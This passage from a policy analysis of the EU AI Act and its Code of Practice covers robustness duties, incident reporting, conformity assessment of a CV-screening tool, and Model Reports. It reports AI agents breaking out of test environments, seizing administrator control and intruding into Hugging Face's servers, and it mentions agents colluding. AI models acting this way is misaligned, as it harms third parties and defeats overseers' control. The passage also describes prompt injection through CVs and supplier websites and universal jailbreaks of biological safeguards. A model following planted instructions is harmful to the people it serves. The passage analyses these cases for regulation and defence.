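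"Lawlessness" in the Code means acting without reasonable regard to the law or to other people's legally protected interests. Getting around a fee to reach data seems to fit, as would sending the police a false tip. But lawlessness is only a tendency that could cause systemic risk, so a provider must consider it when identifying risks but need not prevent every minor instance. The Code also lists "colluding" with other AI models as such a tendency, which describes the message board well.

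Measure 5.1 does not mention prompt injection, but the kinds of adversarial pressure it names are only examples. If one poisoned code library could turn thousands of programming agents into attackers, the provider would have to address that as a cyber offence risk.

Article 15(5) covers third parties who exploit a high-risk system's vulnerabilities, so it fits prompt injection better than any other rule in the Act. It does not fit an agent that misbehaves without outside influence. Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults, more likely applies to that case, whichever side is right about the meaning of "robustness".

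The Code covers internal testing. A provider may proceed with the "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the provider itself. The Code also requires sandboxes, but only to protect against a model copying its own parameters out of the company. A sandbox could meet that requirement and still let an agent attack a third party.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

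Suppose a company builds a purchasing agent on another developer's model, and a planted instruction on a supplier's website makes it pay a false invoice. The developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions better. The company could have set a spending limit or required a person to confirm new payees. The company's customer may have turned off that confirmation.

The Code applies only to the model's developer, but the developer must consider the systems and software that it can reasonably foresee others building around the model. A developer that sells its own agents must also monitor the model inside them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 already included separate safety tests for computer use and coding. The company that built the purchasing agent has no robustness duty under the Act, because buying office supplies is not a high-risk use.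 *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that developers, system providers and users each already lack information that the others have, and that agents make this problem worse.

If the system prompt and harness can change a model's behaviour as much as OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests, a developer that tests only with its own harness knows little about how the model behaves in a customer's. A customer that writes a simpler harness may lose most of the protection without realising it. The safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 include tools that others can use to reduce systemic risk, so the developer could supply its action checks and monitors with the model.

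Responsibility is harder to divide when both the model and its test environment fail. In all four of the break-ins that Anthropic found, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The partner's set-up therefore seems mainly at fault. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so the misconfiguration does not fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

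### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
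| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. The provider can't wait for proof if it already suspects that involvement is reasonably likely.

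The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A root-cause analysis can follow later and must identify any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

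The five-day deadline applied in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, Lawfare, 2026) confirms that OpenAI disclosed the events to both the AI Office and the public.

OpenAI's report was arguably due earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of one of its own services. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The Code does not explain how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and OpenAI did not yet know of any outside victim, so it could reasonably have seen the event as an internal security problem. But a report would have been most useful at that stage, because there was still time to stop the evaluations.

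### Why the next incident might go unreported

Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The wording of the Act and the Code could exclude future incidents from reporting in several ways.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype. The case for reporting was much stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover any model involved. The AI Office could have replied that the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but this argument is more convincing for a model the company plans to sell than for one it never plans to sell.

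The definition of a serious incident is also narrower in the Act than in the Code. Article 3(49) covers incidents involving AI systems that lead to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A provider could therefore argue that an agent's break-in is not reportable if it exposes some private data but causes no serious harm. The AI Office might answer that stolen code and credentials are serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

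A provider may also never learn that its model was responsible for an incident. OpenAI had several clues, since its agents had left credentials in an outside account and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had left fewer traces, both companies might have failed to identify the source. The Code requires providers to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, but OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and did not at first suspect its own models. The AI Office has little capacity to investigate such cases unprompted. Its enforcement unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

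The Code does not require separate reports of near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A provider may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, and should include patterns of near misses when it reports a related serious incident. Most of the actions that Anthropic disclosed in October probably fall below the reporting threshold, because their impact was minimal. The public knows about them because Anthropic chose to publish them. A less open company could have recorded the same events and fixed the fetching tool without telling the AI Office until a later agent caused serious harm.

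## What conformity assessment of a high-risk system would have to show

The Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, including those that companies build on general-purpose AI models, and not for the models themselves. Nobody certifies a frontier model before release, and it carries no CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. The company that sells a hiring tool (the builder, as distinct from the model's developer) must show that the whole product meets Articles 9 and 15.

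### Who checks the evidence

Article 43 sets out two main procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), the builder assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body, an independent organisation designated for this work, examines the builder's quality management and technical documentation. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43* page and includes the EU's July 2026 changes for regulated products.

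| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose builder has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Internal control or a notified body, as the builder chooses |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body |
| Other uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | Internal control only |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the Act's requirements |

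No outsider therefore has to see the evidence for a hiring tool before it goes on sale, though authorities can ask for the technical documentation later. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks. The builder verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

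Self-assessment works well when a builder can measure its product against a detailed standard. No such standard exists yet for robustness, so the builder designs the test, sets the pass mark and grades the result. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

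According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body can demand more tests, and it must run its own if the builder's are unsatisfactory. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters once all other reasonable ways of checking conformity have failed. But if a biometric system runs on a hosted frontier model, the builder has no parameters to hand over, and the annex does not specify who must supply them.

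The notified body also needs expertise in the technology it assesses. The Omnibus introduced codes that specify which technologies each body may assess. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including agents. If the same company supplies both the model and the biometric system, the AI Office is usually responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body.

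### When a model update requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the builder did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change counts regardless of who made it or whether it altered the model's parameters.

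Suppose the developer of the model behind a hiring tool fixes a fault that sometimes delayed answers. This is not a substantial modification if the tool's scores stay the same. But if the developer switches to a model that more often follows instructions hidden in CVs, this affects compliance with Article 15, and the tool needs a new assessment unless the tool's builder had planned for the change.

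The builder can plan for new versions by specifying in its first assessment which tests each must pass. A version that passes would then need no new assessment. The plan does not allow the builder to keep using a version that fails, because the tool must still meet the requirements. Article 43(4) expressly allows pre-determined changes for systems that continue to learn after sale. A hosted model that its developer replaces every few months is not obviously such a system, so the builder would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification.

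Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, argue that important changes to a system can fail to trigger reassessment. One of their two case studies is a high-risk advisory chatbot that searches 84,000 documents to answer questions. Over six weeks, the company rebuilt this collection three times, and the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company did not reassess the chatbot. Paul and Nandy think such a change does not clearly count as a substantial modification, since the model stayed the same.

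The definition is broader than they suggest, because a doubled error rate could well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. Their example does show a practical problem, since the company could not know that compliance was affected until someone repeated the test. They propose running new tests automatically whenever the documents, prompts or model change.

### What evidence Articles 9 and 15 call for

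An assessor would need declared metrics, results for errors and changed inputs, results for deliberate manipulation, and a fallback plan that works.

Article 9 requires the builder to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it sets in advance, but neither article gives a number. Paul and Nandy propose deriving the pass mark from three declared figures:

pass mark = the higher of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

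Suppose a builder claims in its documentation that its tool resists 97% of test attacks, the builder tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The pass mark is 94%. An assessor can see where each figure came from and dispute it. But a builder that claims 85% only has to reach the 90% floor, so the floor matters most, and there is no agreed floor for hiring tools. Paul and Nandy suggest taking it from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists.

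*Lost in Vagueness* distinguishes what must remain stable from the errors and changed inputs it must withstand. A hiring tool's recommendation, for example, should remain stable when an applicant makes a typing error, uses a different layout or lists jobs in another order, but should change when the applicant adds a relevant qualification. A test that rewards only unchanged scores would favour a tool that ignores relevant parts of a CV.

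*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* turns the robustness requirements into seven checks. Five are tests: exposing the system to extreme loads and unusual cases, detecting changes in the data, deliberately injecting faults, red-teaming, and comparing the system's stated confidence with its performance. The other two concern backup components and a way to hand control to a person. The checks are useful to an assessor, but they don't define what counts as passing. For instance, the red-teaming check covers whether adversarial testing took place, but not how skilled the testers were.

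Fallback plans are especially important when the model is hosted. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies relying on them had to manage without them. A hiring firm with enough recruiters could have them read every CV. It could also switch to another model, but it would need test results for that model too.

#### Tests for language models and for image classifiers

Much of the research on measuring robustness concerns image classifiers, which put each picture into one of a fixed set of categories.

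| Evidence | Usable for language models | Made for image classifiers or other narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Comparison with expert judgements | Precision, recall and similar measures on labelled examples |
| Changed inputs | Misspellings, substituted words, rewritten sentences | Noise, blur, weather effects, images from another hospital |
| Manipulation | Collections of jailbreaks and planted instructions, skilled human attackers | Standard sets of attacks that make small, calculated changes to an image |
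| Mathematical proof | Some results for text classifiers when an attacker can only swap words | Proofs that no change below a set size alters the result |

The image methods transfer poorly to text because they depend on measuring the size of a change. With an image, a tester can limit how much each pixel may vary and then search for the worst case within that limit. Text has no comparable measure, since a short sentence hidden in a CV can affect the output more than several added paragraphs. Formal proofs also require the model's parameters, which the builder of a tool on a hosted model does not have.

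Even for images, early robustness results were often too optimistic. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a study that retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks. Robustness was lower than first measured in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Tests for language models are newer and less standardised. Talluri lists HarmBench, which covers 18 attack methods and 33 models, and AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 tests with planted instructions. Neither was designed for hiring decisions, so a builder could use them to find types of attack but would still need its own CVs for testing.

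A builder can make its task easier by limiting what the tool produces. If the final output is "interview" or "reject", the builder can treat the tool as a classifier and count errors and changed decisions, even though the tool uses a language model. If the tool also writes a free-text assessment for recruiters, those counts don't capture how the text influences them.

### Where the European standards stand

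A harmonised standard could settle many of these questions. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on robustness, accuracy, risk management and other requirements for high-risk systems, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is developing them. The table combines the July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, with the entry for the cybersecurity draft in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

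| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, submitted for enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |
| Robustness | No standard with this title among the main projects | Unclear |

Portail Qualité names only 17 of the committee's 35 drafts, so a robustness standard could be among the rest. In 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* predicted that a general "AI trustworthiness framework" would cover robustness, but the three parts on the July list cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The list also includes a draft on evaluating computer vision. The counterpart for language, ISO/IEC 23282, covers accuracy and is still being developed internationally.

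The published standard, EN 18286, covers how a company manages its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17. A company could comply fully with the standard and still sell a hiring tool that follows any instruction an applicant hides in a CV.

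A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has the reference published there.

To speed up delayed standards, CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to let some drafts skip the final formal vote. A draft is published directly if the enquiry, the stage at which national members and stakeholders comment, has a positive outcome, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the acceleration measures, which also included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus and have serious unintended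 consequences. Speed is a particular problem for robustness because a builder could gain the presumption of conformity by following a first version whose known weaknesses have not yet been corrected.

#### Does robustness need separate standards for each use?

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that general standards cannot give builders enough guidance on robustness because the relevant threats depend on the use, the data and the type of model. It compares an image classifier for kidney cancer with one for tuberculosis. The first was tested against six kinds of deliberate attack. The second was trained on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Both studies used the same measure of performance, but neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find.

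The paper proposes a shared general standard with more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of recommended tests that builders could add to. The collection could keep up with new attacks better than a standard that takes years to revise. But its entries would be informative only, so following them would not create a presumption of conformity.

The criticism is convincing about pass marks but less so about test methods. Hidden instructions in a CV and in a loan application exploit the same weakness, so a common standard could require builders to test for both in the same way. Separate standards for hiring and lending could then set how often an attack may succeed. The existing drafts are already late, and writing a complete standard for every use would probably add to the delay.

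### Vouching for another company's model

Two duties in the Act are meant to help a builder that cannot inspect the model it uses.

Article 53(1)(b) of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models for companies that build on them. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, accepted inputs and licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

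That minimum does not include test results. The developer must document its testing for the AI Office, but the builder has no automatic right to see those documents. The builder could argue that a tendency to follow planted instructions is a "limitation" it needs to know about. The developer could answer that a general warning is enough, or that the details are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

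The second duty, under Article 25(4), is to agree in writing on information and technical access. The European Union added AI models to the article's wording in July 2026, which removed any doubt that it covers them. A breach can now cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Developers are exempt for tools and components they release under an open-source licence, except general-purpose models.

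So in principle, even the developer of a freely downloadable model has to make such an agreement with every company that uses it in a high-risk system. This seems hard to do when the developer does not know who has downloaded the model. A small recruitment software firm has a different problem with a large developer, which may offer it only standard terms. The firm can point to the threat of a fine, but the article does not list the minimum contents of an agreement, so the developer can still offer very little.

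Builders can learn a good deal from the system cards that developers publish. But developers run the tests reported in those cards with their own software and on tasks they choose, so the results may not hold in someone else's product.

Paul and Nandy argue that a builder can rely on the developer's summary of the model's training data and should document only the layers it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data. In the chatbot case, the developer's summary was available, but the company had no documented source for a third of its 42,000 fine-tuning examples. This division is sensible for training data but does not work for robustness, because Article 15 applies to the finished system, so the builder has to test it whatever the developer's documents contain.

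### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends "interview" or "reject". The tool runs on a hosted frontier model that the company cannot inspect. The Act requires internal control for hiring tools, which means the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. All figures in this example are invented.

#### CVs with hidden instructions

The company copies 400 CVs that the tool has rejected, adds a hidden instruction to each copy, and runs the copies through the tool. The tool recommends 14 of them (3.5%) for interview.

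This figure means little without a comparison, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The company therefore runs the 400 original CVs a second time, and the tool recommends eight (2%). The hidden instructions seem to have added 1.5 percentage points, but with only 400 CVs that difference could easily be due to chance. The same rates with 4,000 CVs would be clear evidence that the instructions had an effect. The repeat results also show a separate problem, which is that one rejected applicant in 50 would have got an interview by applying again.

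The test covers only the wordings the company tried, and applicants may share a more effective one online. The company should therefore have skilled testers look for the most effective wording and report its success rate separately.

The company can get stronger evidence from safeguards outside the model. It could convert every CV into an image of the page and extract only the text a person can see. An assessor can check that converter by reading its code and feeding it test files, without access to the model. The result remains valid when the model changes. The converter cannot stop an applicant from writing a visible instruction, but a recruiter who opens the CV can at least notice it.

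#### A silent model update

Six months later, the developer replaces the model but keeps its name, so the company's test results no longer apply to the model that scores CVs.

The company can detect many such changes by running a fixed set of test CVs every day. Suppose it uses 50 rejected CVs with hidden instructions, chosen so that the tool recommends each only 0.5% of the time, and raises an alarm if the tool recommends two or more. It would get a false alarm on about 2.6% of days, or roughly once every five or six weeks. If the update raises the rate to 5%, the company has a 72% chance of noticing on the first day and a 92% chance within two days, assuming the results are independent. It may then need to recheck the applicants whom the tool assessed between the update and the alarm.

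An alarm shows that something changed, but not what. The developer may have replaced the model, adjusted a safety filter or started sending some requests to a different model. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, requests about virology still went to a weaker model. A hiring tool that routed requests by topic in this way might score a virologist's CV with one model and everyone else's with another. A daily test that included no virologists' CVs would not detect this.

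The company's written agreement with the developer can fill some of these gaps. It should provide for a dated model version that stays the same for a stated period, notice before the developer withdraws that version, notice of changes to filters and routing, and a record of which model handled each request. With enough notice, the company can run its full tests before using the new version on any applicant.

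| What the company wants to show | Evidence it can produce | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Text that recruiters cannot see never reaches the model | Inspection and tests of the file converter | That the model ignores instructions in visible text |
| Known hidden instructions rarely work | Comparisons with unaltered CVs, including the uncertainty | That no untested wording works better |
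| The company will notice a model update | Daily results on fixed CVs, and the developer's notices | That nothing outside the test set has changed |
| Nobody tampered with the model's training data | A statement from the developer | Whether the statement is true |
| Recruiters can take over | A rehearsal with the model switched off | That they would notice a wrong score while the tool seems to work |

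The fourth row is the hardest to improve. Article 15(5) names corrupted training data as a threat that builders may have to address, but if someone had trained the model to favour CVs containing a particular phrase, the company would be very unlikely to find that phrase by testing the model from outside.

If the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the model would change only when the company changed it. Testers could also examine the parameters, although even that might not reveal tampering. The company would lose the hosted provider's classifiers, but those mainly guard against weapons and cyberattacks and do little to stop an applicant from inflating a score. An open-weight model may therefore be easier to assess as part of a hiring tool, even though it is hard to defend under Article 55.

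## Justifying a release to the AI Office

A provider that follows the Code must write a Model Report, a document similar to a conformity file, explaining to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must give the Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, the provider must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for the release and any important changes in the risk landscape. The test results and the description of the safeguards can follow three weeks later, when the model may already have millions of users.

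### What the report has to contain

The table summarises Measures 7.1 to 7.5, in which Samwald and colleagues set out the contents.

| Measure | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | How it built the model, how people use it, which versions exist, how it is meant to behave and which topics it should refuse |
| 7.2 | A detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
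| 7.3 | Risk estimates, all relevant test results with samples, and every safeguard with its limitations |
| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons why no outside evaluator took part |
| 7.5 | Changes that affect risk more widely, such as written reasoning that has become harder for people to read |

Under Measure 7.3, the provider must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. The difference shows how much the release depends on the safeguards.

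The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but five samples reveal little about grading errors. If the graders got one answer in ten wrong, there would be a 59% chance that all five samples were graded correctly. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. It can ask for more than five, and should whenever automated judges scored the test.

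The description of limitations should cover each safeguard. For a biology classifier, the provider might list the kinds of disguised requests that still get through.

Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and a provider does not endorse their reports by including them. The provider must include critical reports as well as favourable ones, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company might therefore keep a damaging report out of the file by writing strict confidentiality terms into the evaluator's contract.

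The conditions under which the justification would fail may be its most useful part for a regulator, because the provider writes them before it knows what will go wrong. They need to be specific, because a provider that writes only that "a significant decline in robustness" would undermine its case can decide later what counts as significant.

Smaller companies may give less detail. The public sees at most a summary, which the provider must publish only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template. It is written for a hypothetical company and covers what Model Reports contain and how they are updated.

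### A sample argument about biological weapons

The earlier worked example can be turned into the core of a Model Report. As before, every figure is invented. Suppose a provider hosts a model that, without safeguards, could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon. The provider uses classifiers, refusal training and account monitoring. It accepts a risk of no more than 0.01 expected disasters a year, and it claims that the model stays at half that level:

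50 attackers × 5% who get a universal jailbreak × 10% who finish before a ban or patch × a rise of 2 percentage points = 0.005

Each figure needs its own evidence, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence the provider could offer | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 capable people a year try | Government threat assessments, signs of misuse in the provider's own accounts | Evidence of more attempts |
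| At most 5% get a universal jailbreak | Hours that skilled testers needed to break the full set of safeguards, results of automated attacks | A published universal jailbreak, or a much better way of finding one |
| At most 10% of those finish before a ban or patch | Exercises in which testers use ordinary accounts and the monitoring team has no warning | A jailbreak that sets off no alarms |
| The model raises the chance of disaster by at most 2 percentage points for those who finish | Studies of people working with and without the helpful-only version | New tools or more computing time that make the model more helpful |

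The safety margin is the other 0.005 a year. A published jailbreak could use it up quickly. If every attacker had one, the 5% would become 100% and the risk would rise to 0.1 disasters a year. Assuming that risk builds up evenly over time, the margin would last for *t* years, where:

*t* × (0.1 − 0.005) = 0.005, so *t* ≈ 0.053

The margin would last about 19 days, and probably less in practice, because attackers with a finished jailbreak no longer set off alarms while they search for one. If half of them finished instead of a tenth, the margin would last less than four days.

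The provider can now write a condition that somebody else could check. The justification fails if public universal jailbreaks for biological requests work for more than three days in total in any year. To stay within that limit, the provider needs a way to block whole topics immediately while it works on a patch. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company took about three weeks to bring the model back with a new classifier.

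#### Where the evidence is weakest

The number of attackers is still the weakest figure. The provider can only state its guess and show how the result would change if the guess were wrong.

There is also little public evidence about how many attackers a provider stops in time. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) reports that a group of experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to signs of biological risk. A provider that relies on bans should therefore report how long its staff took to notice test attacks, and how much help the testers had received by then.

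Evidence about how much a model helps people tends to be out of date. A February 2026 study listed by GovAI measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices in biology. Such studies take months, and developers now release new models much faster than that. The provider therefore has to use results from an older model to argue about a newer one, or rely on benchmarks that do not involve people.

The 5% figure is the best supported, but testers measure hours of expert effort, so the provider still has to guess how many attackers would put in that many hours.

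The sample argument also leaves out trusted access programmes, in which the provider vets customers and gives them weaker safeguards. GovAI found that evaluations have mostly focused on standard public releases and have covered these programmes less consistently. The provider would need a separate calculation for these customers, with fewer possible attackers but a much higher chance that each gets dangerous help.

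### What a newly published jailbreak triggers

Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A jailbreak that works for a single question and stops working the next day would probably leave the sample argument intact, but a universal jailbreak that stayed in circulation for a week would meet the condition the provider had set for itself.

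A new method of attack can be grounds for an update even if nobody has used it against the model in question, because the Code's grounds include material improvements in evaluation methods. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that AISI researchers described in February 2026 could qualify, at least for providers with similar safeguards. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model are also grounds, so a provider has to keep track of those involving its competitors' models.

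Once a ground for an update exists, the provider has to:

- repeat the full risk assessment, reusing only the parts that are still appropriate;
- strengthen its safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, until the risk is acceptable again;
- revise the Model Report, recording what changed and why, and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the new version.

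The provider may also have to review its whole Framework if the jailbreak shows that its safeguards have become materially less effective. If the jailbreak has already contributed to serious harm, the separate deadlines for incident reports also apply.

The Code requires providers to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline. A six-month backstop applies to a provider's most capable models, with exceptions if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. In the sample argument, six months would be far too long, because a public jailbreak could exhaust the margin in days.

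The rule is stricter for deliberate changes. If a provider makes a change that requires an update, it must finish both the assessment and the report before releasing the change. A patch that only strengthens a safeguard should not require an update, since it does not undermine the justification, so the provider can release it at once. Loosening a filter to reduce false alarms may require one. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, the question under the Code was whether the change materially weakened the case for the release.

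A provider might answer that a classifier is separate from the model, so changing the classifier does not change the model. The drafters made that argument difficult by stating that all the Code's measures should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### Monitoring and outside access after release

A provider cannot update its report if it does not know that its safeguards have failed. Measure 3.5 therefore requires monitoring after release, and the provider must consider suggested methods including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums, social media and known malware. A provider that hosts its model can also read model reasoning that users never see.

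Outside evaluators receive free access, which includes the model's written reasoning where it exists. This reasoning may show that the model recognised a test. The provider chooses the evaluators but must publish criteria for assessing their applications.

Samwald and colleagues also barred providers from training on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise a provider could train its model to refuse the exact attacks used in a test, and the next result would look better even if slightly different attacks still worked. But withholding permission may delay a useful fix, so providers and evaluators need to agree in advance on how to handle dangerous findings.

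The Code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators but does not specify how many. A provider could try to meet this requirement with one or two friendly organisations, which is one reason the AI Office's own power to examine models is important.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in its answers on the AI Act Service Desk. The Commission has held such dialogues since August 2025 and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the formal powers as a sequence that becomes more intrusive at each step.

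| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, if the information is insufficient or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see which attacks the evaluators try. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, which should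 rule out banning the evaluators' accounts partway through.

Outside experts can carry out evaluations for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because they often work for the companies whose models they would examine.

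In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the provider has broken the law. This is the power best suited to a dangerous model whose safeguards have just failed, because an ordinary case would take much longer.

A provider can also end a case by offering commitments. Under Article 93, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way. For robustness, a provider might usefully commit to blocking any public jailbreak within a set time, since the Office could check whether it had done so.

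Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Three per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can also be fined for refusing to provide information or access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for these refusals, but Article 101 sets a single maximum for all the breaches it covers.

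The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, not the Code. A provider that ignores Measure 5.1 breaks a voluntary commitment and loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but the Commission still has to prove that the provider breached Article 55.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The first formal requests for information, made on 24 August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some providers received none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

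Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October Virkkunen said the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Measure 3.5 also covers external evaluation and monitoring, so providers should expect questions about what they do both before and after a release.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

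The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. It asked the companies about every time their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no finding of a breach, no order and no fine.

Calling this an investigation is fair, but the Commission can request information without opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine, and it has not announced any such proceedings.

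Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research models. The Model Report has a similar gap, because a provider must submit one only when it puts a model on the market. The internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed one. At most, the AI Office would have learned about the prototype from the report on an earlier model, which must describe in general terms how the provider's more advanced models may differ over the next six months.

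### Can the Office check the evidence?

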